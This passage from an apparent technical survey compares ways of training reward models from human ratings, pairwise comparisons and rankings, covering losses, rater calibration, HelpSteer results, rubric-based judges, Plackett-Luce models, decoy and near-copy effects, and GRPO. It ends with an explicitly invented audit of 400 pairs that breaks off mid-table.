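The simplest method is regression on the rating itself, using the squared-error loss described earlier. When several people rate the same response, that loss is lowest if the model's score equals their average rating, so the model learns the average. Averaging assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 7. It also gives the same score to a response that everyone rates 4 and one that half the people rate 1 and the other half rate 7.

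Ordinal regression assumes only that higher ratings are better. In the standard version, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learned thresholds divide the reward scale into one interval per rating:

$$P(a\le k\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(\zeta_k-r(x,y)\big), \qquad L_{\text{ord}}=-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_a-r(x,y))-\sigma(\zeta_{a-1}-r(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the threshold between ratings $k$ and $k+1$, and the expression in square brackets is the probability of the rating $a$ that the labeler gave. The outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity. If the thresholds on a five-point scale are −3, −1, 0 and 2, a response with a reward of 1 has a 46% chance of getting a 4 and a 27% chance of getting a 5. The ratings cover unequal ranges of reward, since a 4 covers two points and a 3 only one.

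Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on graded comparisons, not single ratings. They moved training labels by one level to imitate a miscalibrated scale. Even when they moved every label, accuracy hardly changed on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the reward model should score the better response higher. The thresholds had adjusted to the shift. This is reassuring about a scale that everyone misuses in the same way, but less so about labelers who differ from one another, because the method uses one set of thresholds for all of them.

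A third option is to convert the ratings into pairs, treat the higher-rated response as the winner, and use the same pairwise loss as for comparisons. This needs no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings, but it discards how far apart the ratings were and how high they were. It usually discards ties too.

Finally, the developer can reduce each rating to good ($b=1$) or bad ($b=0$), or collect thumbs up and thumbs down in the first place:

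$$L_{\text{bin}}=-b\log\sigma(r(x,y))-(1-b)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)$$

The best-fitting score is the log odds that a rater calls the response good. The training data records only whether each rating clears the cutoff, so a bare pass counts as much as a perfect rating.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use good and bad labels to train the language model directly, without a reward model. For a good response, their loss is

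$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\lambda_D\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely training has made the response, $z_0$ is a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall, $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ is the weight on good responses. For a bad response, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ swap places and a separate weight applies. The loss is nearly flat at the extremes, so the model largely ignores examples that it finds very hard to fit. Some of those are mislabeled, but others may be worth learning from.

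In one test, a model trained this way on a single response per prompt beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with direct preference optimization on the full set of pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the two models performed about equally well, even though the first was trained on 72% less data.

The choice among these losses alone can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose ten people all rate response A 5 out of 7, while eight of them rate response B 7 and two rate it 3. Regression ranks B higher because its average is 6.2, against 5.0 for A. A pairwise loss also ranks B higher because eight of the ten people rated it above A. But if a rating of 4 or more counts as good, all ten people rated A good and only eight rated B good, so the binary loss ranks A higher.

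### Strict and lenient raters

If a strict rater and a lenient rater judge different responses, their ratings can put the responses in the wrong order, but this error can be corrected. In this example, both raters prefer A to B and B to C, but each rates only two of the three. The numbers in parentheses are the ratings they would have given if asked.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | (7) | 6 | 5 |
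| Strict rater | 4 | 3 | (2) |
| Average of the ratings collected | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average after centering | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The averages put C first and A last because only the lenient rater scored C and only the strict one scored A. Centering restores the right order by subtracting each rater's average (5.5 for the lenient rater, 3.5 for the strict one) from that rater's ratings. If both had rated everything, the plain averages would also have given the right order.

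Centering works best when all raters see a similar mix of responses. If one rater sees two excellent responses and another sees two terrible ones, centering makes both sets look equally good. Assigning responses at random helps, and so does having raters score some of the same responses. In the table, both raters scored B, and the three-point gap between their ratings shows how much stricter one of them is.

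Some people also stretch or compress the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for both habits by fitting a line, $a=\alpha_j r+\beta_j$, from the reward model's score to each person's ratings. The offset $\beta_j$ captures how generous person $j$ is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ how widely they spread their ratings. Since a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, the method pulls it toward the average for everyone:

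$$\hat\alpha_j=\omega_j\,\alpha_j+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$ is the average slope, $\tau^2$ is how much true slopes vary between people, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this person's slope. The fewer ratings someone has given, the more the estimate relies on the average. The offset is estimated the same way.

For 1,394 people in PRISM, who scored responses on a 100-point scale, fitting a separate line for each person instead of one line for everyone reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Nearly all of the improvement came from the offsets. The remaining error is large, so differences in scale use explain only a small part of why ratings are hard to predict. The correction needs about five ratings per person, and with only three it did worse than the common line.

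These corrections don't repair a true preference reversal. Raj proves that a correction with a positive slope never changes the order of a list of responses, so best-of-n picks the same response with or without it. In the earlier accuracy-and-polish example, people preferred A in comparisons but rated it 5.6 and B 6.8. Centering turns those ratings into −0.6 and +0.6, so B is still rated higher. Centering can fix an order that came from mixing different people's scales, but it can't change the order in which any one person rated the responses.

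*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) describes a way to correct ratings using labelers' written explanations. GPT-4 reads each rating with its explanation and assigns a score from 0 to 100 under a rubric, so two responses that the same person rated equally can get different scores. The rescaling didn't change the overall correlation between labelers, so it didn't remove their disagreements.

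### What the HelpSteer datasets tried

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how one group of developers handled these problems. For the first dataset, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People rated each response independently, so they had nothing to compare it with. Hsee's work on evaluability suggests that this makes some qualities hard to judge, such as whether an answer is complete.

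Ratings also bunched near the top, with coherence averaging 3.30 out of 4. This is common. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of ratings were above 4 on a seven-point scale, and many were 7s. Bunching near the top produces ties among the best responses, which are the ones best-of-n selection depends on comparing.

For the second dataset, at least three people rated each response, and each person rated two responses to the same prompt in succession. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2* that rating the two in succession made the scores better calibrated, since a much better response should get a much higher score. It also makes these ratings closer to joint evaluation than the word "rating" suggests. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but some of that rise was automatic, because the researchers kept the three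 ratings that agreed most and dropped responses with wide disagreement.

A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on the new ratings with squared error scored 88.8% on RewardBench, up from 66.1% with the original HelpSteer. The prompts and responses had also changed, so the gain didn't come from the new rating procedure alone. Because the responses were better, the ratings bunched together even more, with coherence now averaging 3.64.

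In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then released comparisons of the same responses, which allowed a direct test of the two kinds of training. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5%, and a version that multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference scored 92.7%. They concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

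That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. In a single task, labelers saw both responses, rated them, and then said which they preferred. Unsurprisingly, the rating differences and the preferences had a correlation of 0.90. The test shows that the two losses work about equally well on labels people gave together, but not that ratings collected separately would lead to the same reward model as comparisons. RewardBench accuracy also can't show whether two reward models would pick the same response from a large pool.

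Even in this setup, the comparisons added information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent preference. In early experiments, the researchers also found pairs derived from ratings less effective for Bradley-Terry training than pairs collected as comparisons. They suspected that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who compare them.

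### Rubrics and reward models that reason

By 2025, developers were increasingly replacing a single overall score with judgments on written criteria. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue for yes-or-no answers because people interpret longer scales differently and struggle to say where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins. They used a language model to extract criteria from labelers' written feedback, such as "code readability: no". They removed criteria that a response only partly met, then kept only those that matched across all the labelers, about 100,000 of 1.2 million.

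They trained a model to answer whether response $y$ meets criterion $c$, and used its confidence as the reward:

$$r(x,y,c)=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x,y,c)-\log P(\text{no}\mid x,y,c)$$

This reward model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. But the researchers had chosen a suitable criterion for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 70.9%, so most of the advantage came from matching the criterion to the category.

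Other reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that this approach failed with an ordinary Llama model as the starting point and worked only with one already trained to reason. The reasoning version in *RLBFF* reached 81.4% on JudgeBench, but it took more than ten seconds per task, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the version that answers immediately.

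The reasoning version did worse on PrincipleBench, which also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition, scoring 83.8% against the immediate version's 91.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because they learned to reason on mathematics and code. The two versions had different base models, so this comparison alone can't show that reasoning caused the gap, but all five reasoning models tested scored lower on PrincipleBench than all four that answered immediately. Evidently, a judge given a written criterion may still apply others.

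### Who sets the weights?

Scoring attributes separately doesn't settle how much each should count. To get a single reward from HelpSteer2's attribute scores, the developers used

$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

They chose the weights that best separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones in RewardBench, so the formula relies on pairs as well as on the ratings behind the attribute scores. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94 in the dataset, so the formula counts much the same thing twice.

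The developers could instead have estimated the weights from labelers' overall ratings. In the original HelpSteer data, a weighted sum of the other four attributes explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. But people can weigh attributes differently when rating than when comparing, so the estimated weights would depend on which kind of data the developers used. In the accuracy-and-polish example, A beats B if accuracy gets more than four-sevenths of the weight and loses if it gets less. The developer can't determine the right weight from the attribute scores, however precise they are.

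Rubrics have the same problem in a less visible form. If a rubric has four one-point items on formatting and one on accuracy, formatting gets 80% of the weight. Some reward models, including DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, write their own criteria and so determine the weighting themselves. Separate scoring therefore moves the weighting from the labeler to whoever writes the rubric. This is an improvement in one respect, because other people can read the weights and object to them.

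### When the level matters

Ratings can record that both responses are bad, but a comparison can do so only if the form includes an option for it. HelpSteer2-Preference included the option "Neither response is valid", and the researchers left those answers out of training.

Regression scores also keep the meaning of the original rating scale. A helpfulness score near 4 means the response is close to perfect, whatever the prompt, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The scores of the best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and no score in that range marks a response as acceptable.

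Harm limits also need a level, since the less harmful of two dangerous answers may still be unacceptable. But a limit makes differences in raters' strictness more important. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the harm scores of the more and less consistent raters differed by 13 points. If a prompt averages 45 out of 100, one half of the raters would put it at 51.5 and the other at 38.5. With a limit of 50, whether the prompt is allowed would depend on which half rated it.

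Centering doesn't help here because it removes the level that the limit depends on. Written definitions of each score have limited benefit. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), trained annotators had a detailed rubric and an example of a perfect answer, yet two of them gave the same score from 1 to 5 only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time. A safer approach is to have everyone rate a shared set of reference responses, including some that are clearly over the limit. The developer can then use those ratings to adjust for each person's strictness without removing the level.

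## Training a reward model on rankings of several responses

Ranking nine responses to a prompt gives 36 pairwise comparisons and takes a labeler less work than judging each pair separately. OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labelers first rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Labelers could tie similar responses, but the researchers dropped the ties before training.

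### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and developers can train on them with the usual pairwise loss. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each response appeared in as many as eight pairs, so one pass over the data repeated it up to eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

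$$L_{\text{rank}}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the top-ranked response, $y_2$ the next, and so on. The model now scores each response once instead of once per pair. Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. Without averaging, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

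Averaging doesn't make the pairs independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A is automatically above C, so the third pair adds no evidence. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight neighboring pairs determine the other 28. A labeler who overlooks an error in one response can also distort all eight pairs that include that response. A margin of error calculated as if the 36 pairs were separate judgments will therefore be too small.

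### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response, then the best of the rest, until only one remains. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The labeler picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, and then picks B over C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the product, 0.486. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

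Three independent comparisons with the same scores would give A over B, A over C and B over C with probability 0.471. About 13% of the time they would form a cycle, which a ranking can't contain.

To train on rankings directly, developers minimize the negative logarithm of this probability. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this method and splitting rankings into pairs both converge on the true scores if labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough data, training on rankings directly is more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less for the same number of rankings. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which covers learning rewards from ranked segments of an agent's behavior, splitting keeps the data but discards the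 joint structure of the ranking.

### The odds between two responses

Both methods assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the list. In the Plackett-Luce model, the chance of picking A first divided by the chance of picking B first is always $e^{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}$, because the two probabilities have the same denominator. In the example above, A is 2.72 times as likely as B to come first whether the list has three responses or nine. Splitting a ranking into pairs makes the same assumption by treating A's place above B in a list of nine as if the labeler had compared only those two.

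The classic counterexample, from the economist Gerard Debreu, involves near-copies. Suppose half of labelers prefer a warm condolence letter and half prefer a brief one. A developer adds a second warm letter, almost identical to the first. Labelers who like warmth rank the two warm letters highest, in either order, and the others rank the brief letter first. Every pair still splits evenly, so the three letters should have equal scores and each get a third of the first choices. But the brief letter gets half of them, and each warm letter gets a quarter.

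The scores now depend on how the developer uses these rankings:

| Training data and method | Brief letter's score compared with each warm letter's |
|---|---|
| First choices only | 0.69 higher |
| All pairs, with the pairwise loss | Equal |
| Full rankings, with the Plackett-Luce model | 0.25 lower |

The labelers' preferences are the same in every row. Splitting gives the most sensible scores here, but it hides the problem, because three unrelated responses could produce the same even splits. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for a model in which the values people place on different responses can be correlated. No number of pairwise comparisons can identify those correlations, but choices of the best of three can. A developer who collects rankings and keeps only the pairs discards the evidence of which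 responses appeal to the same people.

### Near-copies and decoys

Adding an inferior response can also lead more people to choose a similar but better one, which is called the attraction effect. In the earlier example, response A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for polish, while B scores 5 and 8. A third response scoring 7 and 3 is worse than A in both respects but more accurate than B. Nobody has a good reason to choose this decoy, but its presence might lead more people to choose A over B. Near-copies of equal quality usually take votes from each other instead.

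Some language models have shown the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts a 1982 experiment on consumer products to language models choosing among brands, and argues that instruction tuning produces such biases. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they chose between job candidates. The effect depended on the decoy's qualifications. GPT-4 showed none in the first test with mechanical engineers, but clear patterns appeared across occupations when the researchers varied the decoy. These models are now old, and it is much easier to tell that one candidate is worse than another from numerical qualifications than to tell that one essay is worse than another.

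More recently, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated language models' preferences from choices between two hotels and used them to predict choices among five. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so preferences carry over to longer lists to some extent. The study didn't test for decoys, and the wrong predictions could come from changes in the odds between options, random choice or a poor fit.

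In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a third response changes how AI judges rank the other two. They gave Llama 3 judges responses A and B with a third response, then replaced the third. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the third response came first in the list, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. The researchers didn't repeat identical lists, so an unknown share of these reversals is ordinary variation. They also didn't design the third response as a decoy.

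Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran a better-controlled test of near-copies. Four AI judges made 138,400 judgments, each time picking the best of two or three answers to one of 200 prompts. The third answer came either from a sibling of one of the first two models, such as an earlier version, or from an unrelated model of similar strength. The odds of choosing the model without a sibling over the model with one were about 10% higher when the sibling's answer was present, so the sibling took votes mainly from the model it was related to. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only about 3% and statistically compatible with zero, although two of the judges showed a clear effect. Part of the overall shift may therefore be because sibling models do well on the same prompts.

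There is less evidence from people. In PRISM, where people rated two to four responses on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found a clear shift of this kind only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1. In Chatbot Arena, they found that users chose the stronger of two sibling models more often than the models' overall scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Labelers often rank responses from a single model, which may be even more alike, but it is still a hypothesis that the same distortion affects reward models. No published study appears to have tested for the attraction effect in labelers who rank written responses.

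Irrelevant options affect some models that assign probabilities to a list. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. Removing "not at all important", an answer with little probability, lowered "very important" from 84% to 75% and raised "not very important" from 7% to 15%. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured the effect in Jev, a commercial classification model, over 299,463 calls. After they removed random variation, adding one option typically changed the odds between the right label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. An option similar to the wrong label drew probability away from that label, which is the opposite of the attraction effect.

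The evidence for interference from near-copies is better than the evidence for decoy effects, at least in recent models. Neither effect is predictable enough for a developer to correct rankings with a standard adjustment.

### Does ranking resemble choosing or pricing?

Economists became interested in ranking because it might let them find the value of a bet without asking people to name a price. A person ranks the bet among several sure amounts of money. If they rank it between $6 and $8, its value to them is between those amounts. Researchers can then check whether values inferred this way agree with the person's choices between bets.

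*Can ranking techniques elicit robust values?* (Bateman, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments in which ranking introduced distortions of its own, but the usual preference reversals became much weaker once the researchers controlled for those distortions. *Further evidence of preference reversals* (Oliver, 2006) compares choices, direct valuations and rankings using gambles over life expectancy instead of money. Strict reversals were again less substantial when the values came from rankings than when people stated them directly.

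In these results, ranking is closer to choosing than to pricing, plausibly because people who rank see the options together and don't have to produce an amount. This also fits the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, in which reversals were much rarer when values came from choices. But the distortions are a reason for caution, because if a bet's value depends on which sure amounts are on the list, the experimenter influences the answer by choosing the list.

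Rankings used to train reward models should order responses more like pairwise comparisons than like separate ratings. Features that stand out when responses are side by side, such as a missing step or a confident tone, should influence rankings too. This prediction is tentative because the experiments compared rankings with prices rather than with ratings of text. Ranking a long list may also differ from comparing pairs, since a labeler with nine responses is unlikely to compare all 36 pairs carefully. InstructGPT's labelers had already rated every response when they ranked them, so some may simply have sorted the responses by rating. Because the same labelers gave both ratings and rankings, reversals could be counted directly, but the paper doesn't report a count.

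### Scoring a group of responses together

Many current training methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and reward each one relative to the others. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and sd is the standard deviation within the group. A response that scores 0.6 gets +1.73 if the other three score 0.2, but −1.73 if they score 0.9. The same response becomes more likely after training in one group and less likely in the other.

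This dependence on the group is deliberate, and it can't reverse the order of two responses if the reward model scored each one separately. But it can exaggerate small differences. In a group of two, responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 get −1 and +1, just as they would if they had scored 0 and 1. When the difference is only noise, dividing by the standard deviation makes the training signal as large as it would be for a real difference.

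The group has more influence when a judge sees all the responses before scoring or ranking them, because the other responses can then change which of two responses the judge prefers. Suppose a group has seven warm letters and one brief one, and a randomly chosen judge rewards only the best. If half of the judges prefer warmth and half prefer brevity, the brief letter wins half the time, while each warm letter wins about 7% of the time. Training will make brief letters more common until they make up half of the group. With rewards based on win rates in pairwise comparisons, every letter would win half of its comparisons, and training wouldn't favor either style.

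A different problem with rewards based on rank is that they depend on which other responses are in the ranking. Suppose each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. In the ranking A, B, C, response B gets 0.5. If three more responses are ranked between A and B, its reward drops to 0.2, even though its quality and its order relative to A and C are the same.

Larger groups may make interference worse. In the Jev experiment, Rajput and colleagues found that adding unrelated options to the list typically changed the odds between the two main labels by a factor of 1.3 with four options, 2 with 32 and 2.8 with 255. Category labels are much shorter than responses, so these figures don't transfer directly to training groups.

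Scoring every option separately would avoid the interference. *Prism-1* (2026) takes this approach. In discussing earlier methods, it explains that removing order effects isn't enough, because a model that ignores the order of the options still reads them all before deciding, so each one can affect the scores of the others. When Rajput and colleagues scored options separately, by replacing Jev's single choice with a yes-or-no question for each one, the interference nearly vanished, but the model picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

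## Choosing a format, combining formats and checking the result

Suppose a labeler picks condolence letter A over letter B but gives B the higher rating. To fix this, a team has to decide which answer to trust. Psychologists and economists disagree about whether either answer reflects the labeler's true preference.

### Which answer shows what a person wants?

Slovic argues that when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In one experiment he reviews, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. This is probably because people look for reasons when they choose, and there are nobler reasons to choose clean air, whereas a computer upgrade brings a price to mind.

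The main objection is that this view doesn't tell a developer what to train on. If the form helps create the preference, another form would have created a different one, and neither is a mistake. Slovic and two colleagues replied that survey designers should work as "architects" who build a defensible judgment, not as "archaeologists" who uncover one. This role gives designers a lot of power. The philosopher MacLean saw the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options also shapes what the patient wants. He thought doctors should do this consciously but without dominating the patient.

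Charles Plott argued instead, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), that people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. Under this "discovered preference hypothesis", their later answers deserve more trust. Reversals disappeared in some markets, which supports his hypothesis.

Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes two objections to Plott's hypothesis. Kahneman complained that Plott used psychology only to explain departures from rationality and took rationality itself for granted. Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis and found that people often kept violating standard decision theory after repeating the tasks for money. Labelers also lack the feedback available to traders, who can lose money if they price bets inconsistently. Nobody can tell a labeler which condolence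 letter was the right choice.

Kahneman suggested asking people which of their conflicting answers they stand by. He had informally asked people whether they would buy a ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy one after losing the ticket's price in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched from no to yes on the second question. People who answered in the other order said yes to both. On other problems, people couldn't say which answer was really theirs. Sugden doubts that such judgments are stable, because they may depend on context too. A team could still try this cheaply by showing labelers their own reversals and asking which answer they stand by.

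In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank options directly from choices instead of guessing at a hidden preference. They count $x$ as better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the circumstances. This relation never forms a cycle and never contradicts a choice, but it often leaves the two options unranked. They acknowledge that if an analyst considered every conceivable situation, conflicts might make choices "essentially useless as a normative guide". They allow analysts to exclude choices made under confusing or manipulative conditions, but analysts then need a separate reason to distrust those choices.

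Keeping only the preferences on which both formats agree may leave few, as the five invented responses from the section on pairwise comparisons show. Comparing gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and polish 0.3, while rating gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The two resulting orders agree on only two of the ten pairs, with D ahead of A and B. The best response could still be C (the most accurate), E (the most polished) or D (balanced).

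The judgments alone don't show which format is right. For factual content, a specialist can check for errors, which can give a team a reason to trust one format over the other, but on matters of taste someone has to choose the format.

### Matching the format to the use

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends reward models that score responses independently when each response needs its own score, and pairwise models when relative quality matters more. For preference data, this means using ratings to enforce a threshold, such as a limit on harm, and comparisons to select the best of several responses.

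Many systems need both ratings and comparisons. In the invented example, a team that uses only comparisons selects C, which has a rating of just 5.2. If the team first rejects every response rated below 5.5 and then uses the comparison scores, it selects D.

This is a sensible default, but the format's weights may still be wrong. If labelers overvalue a confident tone when they compare responses, a system that selects responses using their comparisons will have the same fault.

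### Training only on pairs where the formats agree

A team can apply Bernheim and Rangel's idea by keeping a pair only if the same response wins in both the comparison and the ratings. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, this filter would keep only about 40% of the workers' comparisons that had a winner, and 27% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Most of the losses would come from tied ratings, so a filter that removes only strict reversals would keep 79% of the workers' comparisons and 83% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

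Either filter also removes evidence about trade-offs. In the invented example, a pair survives only if the same response wins under both sets of weights. Every accuracy weight between 0.4 and 0.7 then fits all the surviving pairs equally well, but the weight still determines which response the system selects:

| Weight on accuracy | Selected response |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | E |
| 0.55 | D |
| 0.65 | C |

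Because filtering has removed the conflict from the data without resolving it, incidental details of training will determine which weight the reward model learns.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers from people who have no preference, improving the question when people form preferences on the spot, and fixing the task when people misunderstand it. Answers that reflect real differences in values should stay in the data. A filter based only on agreement can't distinguish these cases, so it suits a team that wants a small set of clear examples better than one that needs to learn how people weigh competing qualities.

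### One output for each format

Instead of discarding disagreements, a developer can train one reward model with two outputs:

$$L=L_{\text{pair}}(r_C)+\lambda L_{\text{rating}}(r_R)$$

Here $r_C$ is the score learned from comparisons, $r_R$ is the score learned from ratings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rating loss. Both scores come from the same underlying language model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a related method that trains a separate reward function for each type of feedback on an agent's behavior.

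Having both a rating output and a comparison output lets developers see when the two disagree on new responses. If the outputs select different responses to a prompt, developers can send that prompt to a specialist. They can also use the rating output for thresholds and the comparison output for selection.

Combining the outputs into one score is harder. Comparison scores have no fixed zero and may have a different spread, so the developer has to put both outputs on a common scale for each prompt. Averaging the two invented scores would select D, but it would also give the formats equal weight, which is as much a decision as choosing one format.

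Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that different ways of judging can supply complementary information. For example, judging a lottery by its outcome shows a developer that winning is better than losing, while judging the decision to play also shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Teaching labelers one way to judge

The same researchers tested whether they could make people judge in the way a learning algorithm assumes. People chose between short clips from a driving game, and the target rule was either partial return (the points earned) or regret (the shortfall from the best possible driving). The table shows how often people's choices matched the target rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence:

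| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figures beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The first experiment's method isn't practical, because developers can't display the correct reward when that is what they are trying to learn.

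In the training experiment, people learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practiced on pairs with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs. Training for regret didn't carry over to a new game. The people trained for regret reported more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group, and the control group already followed regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

Training people to use partial return made them follow that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers often performed poorly. The researchers suspected that the data lacked pairs in which one clip reached the goal and the other kept going. Adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind improved the results, so teams that train their labelers still need to show them pairs that reveal what the team needs to learn.

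The main objection is that such training shapes the preference it claims to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in the game, where everyone had learned the same point values. But the trained groups also answered a different question. One group, for example, said which path had the highest "score so far" rather than which they preferred. Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for people trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. Many in the partial return group were apparently applying a rule they only partly accepted.

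Nobody has given labelers point values for condolence letters, so a team that trained its labelers couldn't tell whether the training had changed their preferences or only how they expressed them. Training is easier to defend when the team openly sets a standard, such as putting accuracy before tone. The data then measure how well responses meet that standard, and the team shouldn't present them as people's preferences.

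New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to steer people toward a third rule moved their answers significantly toward regret instead. A team that changes its instructions should therefore test them again.

### An audit of 400 pairs

The following audit uses invented numbers. A team draws 400 pairs at random from the responses it plans to train on. Before collecting judgments, it chooses to check two attributes, length and confidence, and decides that a net shift of 10 points on either would matter.

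Twenty labelers judge 20 pairs each. They compare the responses in one session and rate them one at a time in another, and half start with the ratings. The sessions are separate because people who give both judgments in one task, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, can easily make them match. The labelers also judge 100 of the pairs again in each format. If the judge is a language model, averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as TrustJudge does, would reduce the number of ties.

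Ratings tie in 90 pairs and comparisons tie in 30, including 10 pairs that tie under both formats. The other 290 pairs have a winner under each format. The winners differ in 58 of them, a strict reversal rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Some of this disagreement could be noise, because labelers also contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice in the same format. Among repeated pairs with a winner both times, they contradict their own comparisons in 9 of 90 cases (10%) and their own ratings in 14 of 70 (20%), an average of 15%. Disagreement between the formats is only 5 points higher than that average, and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the reversal rate alone doesn't show that the format matters.

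**Calculate the net shift.** Among the 290 pairs, 200 contain one response that is clearly more confident, and 220 contain one that is clearly longer:

| Attribute | Wins when compared | Wins when rated | Net shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 62% | 50% | +12 points | +6 to +18 |
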